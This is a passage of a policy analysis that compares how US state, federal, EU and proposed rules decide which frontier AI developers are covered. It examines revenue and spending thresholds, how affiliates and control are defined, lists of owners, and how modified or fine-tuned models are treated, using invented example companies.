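| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Above 10^26 | Over $5 billion in revenue *and* at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Previous 36 months |
| Anthropic's framework | Above 10^25 | Over $500 million in AI revenue *or* over $1 billion in AI research spending | One year |
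| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | None | Over $1 billion in general-purpose AI research spending | Previous calendar year, or planned for the current one |

The FRONTIER Act's figures come from the July text, parts of which Trahan has since proposed to change. They are totals over 36 months and include affiliates' money. A company that spends $334 million a year on AI development therefore meets the $1 billion threshold, while Anthropic's test requires three times that amount. The $50 million revenue floor comes to less than $17 million a year.

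The periods also determine how soon a law covers a fast-growing company. If a frontier developer earns $300 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027, California will not treat it as large until 1 January 2028, whatever it releases in 2027. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company's status depends on its totals on the first day of each month. After the Act's first year, a company that qualifies as large has 90 days to publish a framework, register and hire an auditor. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause applies soonest, because it can cover a laboratory in the month its board approves a $1 billion budget.

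The tests also differ in which revenue they count. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count gross revenue from any source. Anthropic's framework counts only revenue from AI. That figure is a better sign that a company is in the AI business, but it is harder to calculate. For example, if a search company puts AI-written answers above its advertisements, nobody can say exactly how much of the advertising revenue comes from AI.

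### And or or

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company is a large developer only if it meets both the revenue and spending cut-offs. A laboratory that spends $6 billion over 36 months with no revenue is therefore not a large developer, and neither is a company with $6 billion in revenue that spends $900 million on AI development. Anthropic's framework requires a company to meet only one of its revenue and spending cut-offs.

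The choice between "and" and "or" has to suit the size of the cut-offs. If the FRONTIER Act kept its present amounts but changed "and" to "or", every frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue over three years would count as large, including some modest businesses. Anthropic can use "or" because both its cut-offs are high.

The FRONTIER Act's $50 million revenue floor seems to serve little purpose. The spending test already exempts small companies, so the floor matters only for a developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI but whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, is below $50 million. Such a developer has very rich backers and few customers, so most of its risky work probably happens internally, where outsiders can see the least of it.

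The top tier has a similar gap. A developer with $40 billion in revenue and $9 billion in development spending over the period would not count as very large, so it would not have to undergo the continuous outside assessment. Neither would one with $4 billion in revenue and $30 billion in development spending.

### Four invented developers

None of these companies has an affiliate, and their revenue and spending have been the same for three years.

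| Developer | Largest model | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield, a research laboratory | 2 × 10^26 | None | $2 billion |
| Marlow, a retailer | 1.2 × 10^26 | $80 billion, none of it from AI | $250 million |
| Bexley, an AI company | 5 × 10^25 | $700 million, all from AI | $400 million |
| Pinder, a start-up | 2 × 10^25 | $30 million, all from AI | $150 million |

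Developers' duties vary widely from one rule to another. "Basic" duties are a transparency report when the company releases a model and reports of serious incidents. "Full" duties also include a published safety framework and the rule's other duties for large developers.

| Developer | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework | Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | Basic | Basic | Full | Covered |
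| Marlow | Full | Basic | None | Not covered |
| Bexley | None | None | Full | Not covered |
| Pinder | None | None | None | Not covered |

If New York and Illinois use California's test, their results match the SB 53 column. Illinois adds third-party audits to the full duties, as Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* explains. California's legislators had removed a similar requirement from SB 53 shortly before it passed, according to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*. All four companies would also have to notify the European Commission if they offered their models in the EU.

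Larkfield's result looks plainly wrong under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. It has the largest model and by far the largest AI budget, but only basic duties. It may not have to publish a transparency report, because the FRONTIER Act requires one only when a developer makes a model available to a third party, and Larkfield has no customers. It would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours, but it would not have to tell the government about the risks of using the model internally, which large developers normally do every three months.

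Even if Larkfield released the model, its report might include little about danger. The Act requires the results of risk assessments carried out under the developer's framework, and only large developers need a framework. But if Larkfield signed a contract worth $51 million, it would become a large developer at the start of the next month, even though its model and staff hadn't changed.

Marlow has the full duties in California because its grocery sales put it over the revenue threshold. This is the usual example of a revenue test covering a company outside AI, but the compute condition makes such cases rare. To meet it, Marlow would have had to spend about $170 million on one training run, and few retailers would do that when they could rent a model from someone else. Being owned by a retailer also doesn't make a model trained with that much compute any safer. Oddly, though, California requires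 more of Marlow than of Larkfield.

Marlow's countable spending under the FRONTIER Act is $750 million over 36 months, so it does not qualify as large. If it spent another $100 million a year on warehouse robots and fraud detection, the total would be $1.05 billion and it would qualify, even though none of the extra money went into its language model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause avoids this by counting only spending on general-purpose research.

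Bexley has $2.1 billion in revenue and spent $1.2 billion on AI over 36 months, so it meets both the revenue and spending tests for a large developer in the FRONTIER Act. It still has no duty to report under the Act because its model's training compute is below 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the training compute for GPT-5, one of the most capable models of 2025, was not much higher than that of Bexley's model. Only Anthropic's framework would cover Bexley, because its compute threshold is lower. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause does not apply because Bexley spends less than half the required $1 billion a year.

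**Pinder.** Pinder owes nothing under any of the four rules, which is the intended result for an ordinary start-up.

California could correct the result for Larkfield by adding "or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending" to its revenue test. Marlow would still have the full duties, and Bexley and Pinder would still have none.

### The dispute over start-ups

Since at least October 2025, David Sacks has accused Anthropic of harming start-ups. That month, as the White House's AI adviser, he blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem," as Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. In August 2026 he said that a federal AI agency would leave models queuing for approval and handicap the United States against China. He made his October warning about most of Silicon Valley after Anthropic's draft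 bill, the AEGIS Act, leaked.

David Sacks returned to the draft's compute threshold on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said that 10^25 FLOPs is about a hundredth of the compute associated with leading models, and that developers of much weaker systems would therefore have to pay for safeguards designed for advanced ones.

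Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already answered the general charge in August. He said the company tries to slow down frontier developers while helping smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or spending, or exempt less capable models.

If the draft keeps the revenue and spending cut-offs, which Baker Botts attributes only to the framework, Amodei has the better argument about which developers it would cover. The cut-offs would exempt Pinder from all duties, even though it is at twice the compute threshold that worries Sacks. Without them, the draft would cover Pinder at once and Sacks would be right.

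Despite his objection, Sacks said that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if limited to "true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St. A revenue or spending cut-off is one way to limit them.

Most of the other criticism came from people who thought the draft too weak. Zvi Mowshowitz collected their reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the case for entity-based regulation, called the draft "astonishingly bad". Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded to four criticisms, about preemption, the power to block models, the size of harm required and the need for updates after the summer's incidents. Mowshowitz's later post reproduces his answers. None of the four criticisms concerned start-ups, so Amodei's August statement, which predates the leak, remains the closest thing to a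 reply to Sacks.

### Whether tiers favour incumbents

Sacks also accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wants rules it can afford to follow and its rivals can't. Exempting small companies doesn't fully answer this, because a rival that keeps growing will eventually lose the exemption.

Suppose the full duties cost any company $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a developer that has just crossed a $500 million threshold, but 0.02% for one earning $50 billion. If the smaller developer makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of revenue, it needs another $50 million in revenue to recover the cost. That might be a reason for a slow-growing company to stay below $500 million, but a company whose revenue is growing fivefold a year would add that much in about three weeks.

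Tiers protect the smallest companies but leave the heaviest relative burden on middle-sized ones. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by reserving its most demanding duty, continuous outside assessment, for the top tier. The Under Secretary can raise the money thresholds as well as the compute threshold, and must review them at least every two years. The official must take inflation into account, so rising prices alone need not bring smaller companies under the law.

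Kahn accepts that large companies find compliance easier, but he thinks the public is still better off with rules. He points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite heavy regulation. Restaurants are a weak comparison for competition among AI developers, because opening one costs far less than training a frontier model, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier. Losing one challenger would matter in a market that small. But a challenger already has to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to enter, so $10 million in reporting costs is unlikely to keep it out.

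The lobbying record doesn't establish why AI companies support disclosure rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which Transformer takes as a sign that they don't expect compliance to be onerous. They might also have endorsed it to gain an advantage over weaker rivals. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but the amount doesn't show why.

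Rules aimed mainly at large companies have also drawn opposition. SB 315 applies only to the largest developers, yet Transformer reports that a network linked to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Utah's HB 286 placed its heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million, and the White House still said it was "categorically opposed". Part of that opposition may be to state regulation itself, which raising the revenue threshold would not address.

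How covered companies share the registry's cost also affects competition. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to charge large developers fees that cover the registry's cost, but doesn't specify how to divide it among them. An equal fee would be hardest on companies that had just qualified as large developers, while a fee proportional to AI spending would put most of the cost on the leading companies.

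## Ownership, control and partnerships between companies

Revenue and spending thresholds work only if the law specifies which companies' money counts. Larkfield, the hypothetical laboratory with a frontier model but no revenue, avoids the full duties under California's SB 53 because it has no affiliates. A retail group called Halden, with $40 billion in yearly revenue, could own Larkfield, pay its bills and record all of the laboratory's sales on its own books. Unless the law counted affiliates' revenue, Larkfield would still avoid the full duties.

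The EU AI Act has less need of such a rule, because its thresholds for general-purpose models don't depend on the developer's revenue.

SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the federal FRONTIER Act all define an affiliate by control, but none defines control or sets a percentage of shares that amounts to it.

### Directly, or through an intermediary

In CounselStack's copy of SB 53, an affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries", so the length of the chain of ownership doesn't matter. If Halden owned Larkfield through a chain of two holding companies, Halden's revenue would still count.

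New York uses the same words as California. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), the official text of the amended RAISE Act, also has California's revenue test of $500 million in the previous calendar year. It adds a definition of "person" that includes a "group of persons acting in concert". Three funds that each held 20% of a laboratory and agreed to vote together could therefore count as one person with 60%. SB 53's own list of definitions has no such entry.

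The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a shorter definition of "affiliate" that omits the word "directly". It covers an entity that, "through an intermediary", controls another entity, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. On a literal reading, this leaves out the most ordinary case, a parent that holds the laboratory's shares itself.

| Structure | Larkfield under SB 53 | Larkfield under the FRONTIER Act, read literally |
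|---|---|---|
| Halden owns Larkfield directly | Large | Not large |
| Halden owns a holding company that owns Larkfield | Large | Large |
| A parent with no revenue directly owns both Larkfield and a rich retailer | Large | Large only if the shared parent counts as an intermediary |

Larkfield spends $6 billion on AI over 36 months, so $50 million in revenue from affiliates is enough to make it a large developer under the House bill. In the second row, Halden could remove that status by dissolving an empty holding company and owning the shares directly.

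The sponsors almost certainly did not want to exempt direct parents. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office says the tiers are measured together with affiliates and mentions no such exception, so a court might read the clause broadly. But the bill carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company facing these penalties could argue that Congress left out the words "directly or indirectly", which appear in the state laws the bill was meant to displace.

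The wording had appeared in June in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the discussion draft behind the bill. It mattered more there because a company was a frontier developer only if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in yearly revenue. A laboratory with a direct parent but no sales might therefore not have been covered at all. The July bill would at least give such a laboratory the basic duties. Trahan's revised version could fix the definition by adding "directly or".

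### Adding up a group

Even with a clear definition of an affiliate, a company can calculate different revenue totals for the same group. For example, a laboratory might earn $200 million from outside customers and $150 million from a sister company that uses its model, while the sister earns $200 million from its own customers. Adding their gross revenues gives $550 million, which is above California's threshold. Consolidated accounts, which exclude sales between members of a group, would show $400 million. SB 53's test uses the companies' gross revenues "collectively", and its definitions don't mention sales within the group.

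California's law leaves open when an acquired developer starts to count as large. If Halden bought Larkfield in March 2027, the revenue that counts would be from 2026, when Larkfield had no rich affiliate. California could include Halden's 2026 revenue and treat Larkfield as large from the day of the purchase, or it could include only the affiliates Larkfield had in 2026 and wait until January 2028. The first reading fits the law's purpose better, because Larkfield's resources change on the day of the sale. The FRONTIER Act's monthly test leaves the same choice open.

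None of the three texts expressly counts affiliates' computing power together. Halden could have one subsidiary train a base model with 6 × 10^25 operations and another continue training it with 6 × 10^25 more. The finished model would probably count as a frontier model in California, since the total includes later training. But a frontier developer must be a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and each subsidiary has used only 60% of the threshold amount.

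This arrangement would probably fail under New York's wider definition of a person, because two subsidiaries that share the work on Halden's instructions are acting in concert. California would have to argue that the subsidiaries were really one developer, or that Halden itself had trained the model through them. That argument might well succeed, but the revenue clause would not help, because it applies only after someone qualifies as a frontier developer.

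### Borrowing a meaning for control

Unlike SB 53, other statutes define "control." *Financial Code section 1470*, a banking provision reproduced by California Public Law, defines affiliates in nearly the same terms as SB 53, but its next line gives "control" the meaning set out in another section of the code. California's legislators therefore had a model for a complete definition in state law.

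A privacy statute, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Tennessee Information Protection Act*, contains a full definition. One company controls another if it meets any of three tests:

- it owns, or can vote, more than 50% of the shares in a class of voting stock
- it controls the election of most of the directors, in whatever manner
- it has the power to exercise a "controlling influence" over the company's management

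The share test sets a fixed threshold, so a company with 60% of the votes has control even if it leaves its subsidiary alone. The influence test depends on the facts of each case, and a company with 30% may still have control if managers in practice do what it wants. Tennessee also treats companies as affiliates if they share common branding, so their shared name would be enough to make Halden Stores and Halden AI affiliates.

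Without a definition of control, a developer with a 45% shareholder has to guess whether that shareholder controls it. Its lawyers would probably start from the ordinary meaning, the power to direct a company's decisions, and then look at similar statutes, some of which stop at majority ownership while others, like Tennessee's, go further. The House bill lets the new Under Secretary write rules on frameworks, verification organisations, modifications, reporting procedures and the size of the thresholds, but doesn't list the meaning of control among them, so the first clear answer might come in a penalty case.

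### A 50% rule in export control

American export law has a much more precise test. The Entity List names foreign companies that face special restrictions on buying American goods and technology. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended those restrictions to any foreign company "at least 50 percent owned" by listed companies, in *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*.

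The rule is not in effect. The department suspended it that November with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), and a year later extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that this is not a repeal. The United States agreed to the suspension in return for China pausing restrictions on rare earth minerals, so the rule's future depends partly on trade negotiations. The Treasury's similar 50% test for companies under financial sanctions remains in force.

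National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains how the Commerce test adds up stakes. If one listed company holds 30% of a business and another holds 20%, the business is covered, even if the two owners are unrelated. Coverage also passes down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of company B, and B owns half of company C, both B and C are covered, although the listed company's economic share of C is only 25%. But if the listed company owned 49% of B, neither B nor C would be covered, even if B owned all of C.

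Board seats and management rights don't count. Excluding them makes some sense for exports, because the seller has to apply the test to its customer. A chip distributor can often find out who owns a foreign buyer, but is unlikely to see the private agreements among the buyer's shareholders. A seller that knows a listed company has a stake in the buyer, but can't tell whether the total reaches 50%, must find out, get a licence or confirm that an exception applies before it ships.

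An AI developer applies an affiliate test to itself and knows its own shareholder agreements and supply contracts, so a disclosure law can reasonably cover ties that an outsider couldn't see. A mistake about an affiliate mostly leads to extra or missing reports, whereas a mistake about an export can stop a sale.

### Control with less than half

An investor with a minority of the votes can win every shareholder vote if enough of the other shareholders stay away. Let *s* be the investor's share of all votes and *t* the fraction of the remaining votes that other shareholders cast. Even if all of them oppose the investor, the investor wins when

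*s* > *t*(1 − *s*), or *s* > *t*/(1 + *t*)

If everyone votes, the investor needs more than half of all the votes for a majority. If half of the other votes are missing, the investor needs just over a third. If three-quarters are missing, the investor needs just over 20%.

Low turnout at shareholder votes is the best reason for presuming control at some figure well below 50%, but this reasoning suits companies with thousands of small shareholders better than AI laboratories. A private laboratory may have a dozen professional investors who read every resolution, so nearly all shares are voted and a 30% holder can lose. Such an investor's power usually comes from a contract, for example a right to appoint directors or to veto a new funding round.

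Kestrel, an invented private laboratory, has a frontier model and $300 million in yearly revenue. Orrin, an invented cloud company, has yearly revenue of $200 billion. Kestrel is a large developer in California and New York if Orrin is its affiliate; otherwise it has only the basic duties. The table applies the Commerce and Tennessee tests to seven alternative ties between the two companies. The last column shows whether Orrin would appear in the list of owners that New York will require from privately held large developers.

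| Orrin's tie to Kestrel | Commerce test: at least 50% ownership | Tennessee test: control | Appears in New York's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the shares, with votes | Met | Met | Yes |
| Exactly 50% of the shares, with votes | Met | Not met by shares alone | Yes |
| 60% of the shares, without votes | Probably met | Not met by shares alone | Yes |
| 15% of the shares, with 55% of the votes | Not met | Met | Yes |
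| 30% of the shares and the right to choose most directors | Not met | Met | Yes |
| 4% of the shares and a veto over the budget | Not met | Arguable | No |
| No shares, but supplies 90% of Kestrel's computing and may copy its models | Not met | Arguable | No |

A share test misses the fourth and fifth rows, where Orrin plainly controls Kestrel, but Tennessee's broader definition covers both. The last two rows are hard to classify even under a broad definition, because a veto lets Orrin block a decision but not make one, and a dominant supplier may have great bargaining power but no say in how Kestrel tests its models.

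Orrin could also own the firm that audits Kestrel. The FRONTIER Act bars a large developer from hiring a compliance auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The rule sets no minimum percentage, so a single share would disqualify an auditor. But it doesn't expressly mention common owners, and Kestrel and its auditor would have no interest in each other, since Orrin holds the interests in both. The auditor must still disclose its conflicts of interest in its report. Verification organisations, which assess only the very large developers, must meet a broader requirement to be independent of the AI industry.

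### Microsoft, Amazon and Google

Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission examined these three partnerships in a January 2025 report. Besides equity, the partnerships included commitments to buy the investor's cloud services, rights to be consulted on certain decisions, and access to the laboratory's models. A disclosure test based only on shareholdings would miss these other ties.

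Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI under merger law, which distinguishes several degrees of power over a company. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft could materially influence OpenAI's policy but did not control it. Microsoft was therefore not OpenAI's affiliate at the time if "control" in SB 53 has a similar meaning, but it was if the word includes material influence. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, so under either meaning the British finding can't show whether Microsoft is an affiliate now.

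Anthropic counts as large even without Amazon's or Google's revenue, because its own annualised revenue in August 2026 was 130 times California's cut-off. OpenAI also counts as large without Microsoft's revenue. The affiliate rule matters more for a laboratory like Kestrel, which has trained a frontier model with a partner's money but hasn't yet built a big business of its own.

Business ties can also affect what a developer must publish once it is covered. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to "a third party", and must publish a transparency report when it does. The definitions don't specify whether a parent company is a third party. Suppose Larkfield gave its model to the 50,000 employees of its parent, Halden. If Halden counts as a third party, Larkfield has to publish a report. Otherwise, Larkfield hasn't deployed the model, and the remaining safeguard is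 the summary of risks from internal use. A lawyer could argue that this summary covers only Larkfield's own use, in which case neither document would cover use by Halden's employees.

A looser partnership avoids this problem. As long as Orrin doesn't control Kestrel, Orrin is clearly a third party, and giving it the model for its products is a deployment. The House bill would let Kestrel withhold the public report if the handover was confidential for security reasons, provided the Under Secretary had received the report by then. Both SB 53 and the House bill also make an exception for access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Partners that work together on research could rely on this exception for some time.

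### Lists of owners

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out what the statement must contain. A private company must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did at any time in the previous five years. Beneficial owners are the people or companies that benefit from the shares, even if the shares are in someone else's name. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more.

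California has no equivalent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) counts the registration programme among the main differences between the two laws. The FRONTIER Act would copy it almost unchanged:

| | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Owners a private company lists | 5% or more, now or in the past five years | 5% or more, now or in the past five years |
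| Owners a public company lists | 50% or more | 50% or more |
| Regular renewal | Every two years | Every year |
| Earlier renewal | When the model changes owner or the information materially changes | When the model changes owner or the information materially changes |
| Penalty for operating without a statement | $1,000 a day | $10,000 a day |

These percentages determine only what a covered company must report. An investor doesn't control a developer just because it owns 5%, and its revenue isn't added to the developer's. The list of owners is still useful because a regulator that knows who owns 30% of a developer can ask what other rights that investor has.

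At 5%, a private company has at most 20 current owners to list, which takes little work. The threshold for public companies is surprisingly high. If Kestrel sold shares on a stock exchange and Orrin kept 40%, Kestrel's next statement would no longer list Orrin, although Orrin's power over the company might well have grown because many of the new small shareholders wouldn't vote. The drafters may have thought the information unnecessary because securities law already makes large shareholders of listed companies identify themselves. But an official would then have to search other records for information that a private competitor reports directly.

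The two categories can also overlap. A laboratory whose shares aren't traded may have a listed parent company, as Larkfield would if Halden were on the stock exchange. The laboratory then qualifies for the 5% list because it is private, and for the 50% list because its ultimate parent is public. The natural reading is that both apply and the longer list prevails. A developer that wanted to avoid disclosing a 30% partner would argue that the public-company rule replaces the other one, and New York's section doesn't expressly rule that out.

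A more basic weakness is that only large developers file. If Kestrel wrongly decides that Orrin doesn't control it, Kestrel will leave out Orrin's revenue, conclude that it isn't large and file no statement. New York then never receives the list of owners that would have revealed the mistake. Requiring every frontier developer to list its owners would fix this. Few additional companies would have to file, because few have passed 10^26 operations and most of those are probably large already.

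### Presuming control from contracts

A legislature that wanted to cover the cases in the last rows of the Kestrel table could presume control from facts other than shares. For example, it could presume that Orrin controls Kestrel if Orrin holds at least 20% of the shares and supplies more than half of Kestrel's computing, unless Kestrel proves that it makes its own decisions. Putting the burden of proof on the developer, as the EU's presumption about compute does, is reasonable because the developer has the contracts.

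The direct cost is modest when a stake turns a laboratory into a large developer, although the usual worry is that this will keep investors away. The comparison of large and small developers assumes that the full duties cost $10 million a year. That would be 1% of a $1 billion investment, and a partner investing that much has usually accounted for larger risks. It would be 20% of a $50 million investment, but an investor of that size would rarely hold a fifth of a company that can afford a frontier training run.

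Besides its cost, pooling revenue could require rival laboratories to share financial information. If Orrin also held 20% of a second laboratory on similar terms, the law would presume that it controlled both, and the two laboratories would become affiliates of each other. If one had $300 million in revenue and the other $250 million, their combined revenue would make each count as large, even if Orrin's own revenue were ignored. Neither could work this out without learning the other's revenue. A regulator could avoid the exchange by asking Orrin for the total and telling each laboratory only whether it was covered.

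Dependence on a cloud supplier is weak evidence of control by itself. A laboratory may buy 90% of its computing from one company because the price was good, then move elsewhere when the contract ends. The supplier may depend just as heavily on the laboratory's business. Presuming control in every such case would treat ordinary bulk purchases as takeovers. Developers might also spread their training over several suppliers to stay below the threshold, which would make the model weights harder to protect.

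A milder step would be to require developers to report the main terms of any large partnership, such as equity, vetoes, consultation rights, the share of computing that comes from one supplier and the right to copy models. No legal conclusion would follow from these terms. If 20 developers each spent $50,000 a year on reporting, the total would be $1 million a year. The objection is that these contracts reveal prices and plans that rivals would like to see. Filing them with a regulator instead of publishing them would meet most of that objection.

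New York may already be able to ask developers about cloud contracts and vetoes without a new statute. Its disclosure statements must include "all the information required by the office" in addition to the list of owners. The office is the unit of the Department of Financial Services that runs the programme, and it could try to add these questions to its form, though a developer might argue that they go beyond what the legislature intended. The Under Secretary has less discretion under the House bill, which lets the official prescribe the form and manner of the statement but fixes what the statement must identify.

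## Models built from other developers' models

A company can acquire another laboratory's abilities by building on its model, without owning any of its shares. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that the Hugging Face site listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024. If one of these versions proved dangerous, the duty to report could fall on Meta, the company that changed the model, the site that hosts it, or nobody.

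It matters what the second company does with the original model. Hosting or reselling a model leaves it unchanged. Fine-tuning adjusts its weights with extra training that typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Further large-scale training also starts from the existing weights but can use as much compute as the original run, or more. Distillation trains a new model on the older one's outputs without copying its weights. Merging combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them.

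| What the second company does | Who has the duties in the EU | Who has them in California and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts or resells the model | Usually the original developer | The original developer |
| Fine-tunes it lightly | The original developer | Unclear if the original is above 10^26 |
| Trains it further on a large scale | The second company as well, if it adds more than a third of the original compute | Unclear unless the second company alone uses more than 10^26 |
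| Distils it into a new model | The second company, for the new model | The second company, if the new model is above 10^26 |
| Merges it with other models | Unclear | No express rule |

In the EU, a developer that uploads its model to another company's site remains the provider, the Act's term for whoever has the duties, according to the European Commission. But if the developer has clearly ruled out use of its model in the EU, and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company becomes the provider and must document training it did not carry out. The American state laws place their duties on whoever trains a model, so a company that only hosts one has no duties under them.

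The rules are harder to apply to merged models. Suppose a company averages the weights of two models that other developers trained with 6 × 10^24 operations each. The Commission counts the compute used to train both, so the total is 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold for systemic risk. But averaging takes almost no compute, so the company may not count as the provider of the merged model.

### The one-third rule

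The European Commission treats a company that modifies another developer's model as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

Suppose Northgate publishes the weights of its 3 × 10^25 model, which the Commission has classified as having systemic risk, and an invented company called Tarrant trains it further. Tarrant becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original compute, which is 10^25 operations. The Commission then presumes that the new version has systemic risk too, so Tarrant must notify the Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. Its technical documentation need only cover the modification.

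Further training usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so Tarrant would reach the threshold by training on about a third as much data as Northgate did. The Commission chose a relative figure because the same extra data takes more compute on a larger model.

California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed compute figure instead. Fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered would have produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A company could reach that number of operations by training a model with 400 billion parameters on 12.5 trillion tokens, or one with 4 trillion parameters on 1.25 trillion. The fixed figure was practical because a modifier could apply it without knowing how much compute the original developer had used.

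Developers of closed models rarely publish their models' training compute, and many open-weight developers don't either. If Tarrant cannot find or estimate the original model's compute, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold.

| Original model | Line if Tarrant knows the original compute | Line if Tarrant cannot know it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25, with systemic risk | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
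| 6 × 10^24, without systemic risk | 2 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

One developer's secrecy can therefore create duties for another. In the second row, it lowers the threshold by a factor of 60. Tarrant may not know which fallback applies, because the Commission's list of models with systemic risk does not appear to be public. The two fallback figures differ by a factor of 100, so a company that added 10^23 operations would be well above the lower figure and far below the higher one.

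The Commission justifies the one-third figure by arguing that an original developer cannot reasonably foresee the effects of such a large modification. This implies that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller ones, which is doubtful for a model that anyone can download. Compute is also a poor measure of how much a modification matters. Pistillo and Villalobos cite research in which extra training with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute drastically improved performance on particular tasks. A company could therefore give a model a dangerous specialist skill using far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet its test, which it calls "primarily forward-looking".

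### Several modifiers in a row

Suppose Tarrant adds 9 × 10^24 operations to Northgate's model, a second company adds the same amount to Tarrant's version, and a third adds the same amount to the second company's version. Together they have added 2.7 × 10^25 operations, or 90% of the original compute, but none has passed the 10^25 threshold alone. If each company may instead compare the compute it adds with the total compute of the model it received, the threshold rises at every step. Three companies that each add just under a third could then take the total from 3 × 10^25 to about 7.1 × 10^25 without any of them becoming a provider.

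A chain of this kind can also push a model past the systemic-risk threshold. If one developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25. A single company that did all the work would have to notify the Commission, but here the original developer is below the threshold and the modifier has added only 31% to the original compute.

The Commission has no rule for adding up the work of unrelated companies, though it counts work done on the original developer's behalf as the developer's own. It could require each company that modifies the model to pass on a running total, and give the duties to the company that takes the total past a third. That company might have contributed very little, but it would know the total before starting and could choose to build on an earlier version.

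Pistillo and Villalobos propose a lower line and would apply it to fine-tuning in the aggregate. They want to count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, the smallest addition that they think reliably improves a model's general ability. They assume that a model's loss falls in proportion to *C*^(−0.15), where *C* is training compute. Loss varies by about 1% between otherwise similar models, so they look for a fall of 2%, which requires

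0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the compute, or 14.4% more. On the same formula, the Commission's third corresponds to a fall in loss of about 4%. Both lines measure general improvement, so both would miss a small amount of training aimed at one dangerous skill.

### "Substantially modified" in American law

Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 53 both require a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, a phrase that Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes from SB 53. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the Illinois act doesn't define "substantial". Instead, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires each large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough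 to require disclosure. Each developer therefore writes its own test, though the public can see it.

The FRONTIER Act's test for added features is whether the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and this test is better suited to disclosure. It would cover a developer that removed a model's safeguards with very little training, but not one that used a great deal of compute to train the model in Portuguese.

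It is unclear who must report when a company modifies another developer's model. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, as engrossed, defines a frontier model by counting the computing power used in the original training run and in any later modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose Pinder, the start-up with $30 million in revenue, downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^22. If the original run counts towards Pinder's total, Pinder has trained a frontier model and must publish a report. Thousands of hobbyists could face the same requirement.

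If only Pinder's own compute counts, it has no duties, which is the more sensible result. But a company that added 9 × 10^25 operations to the same model would also have no duties, even though the finished model would have taken 2.9 × 10^26. The original developer hasn't deployed that version, so it probably wouldn't have to report on it. California's wording favours this second reading because it refers to the computing power that the developer itself uses.

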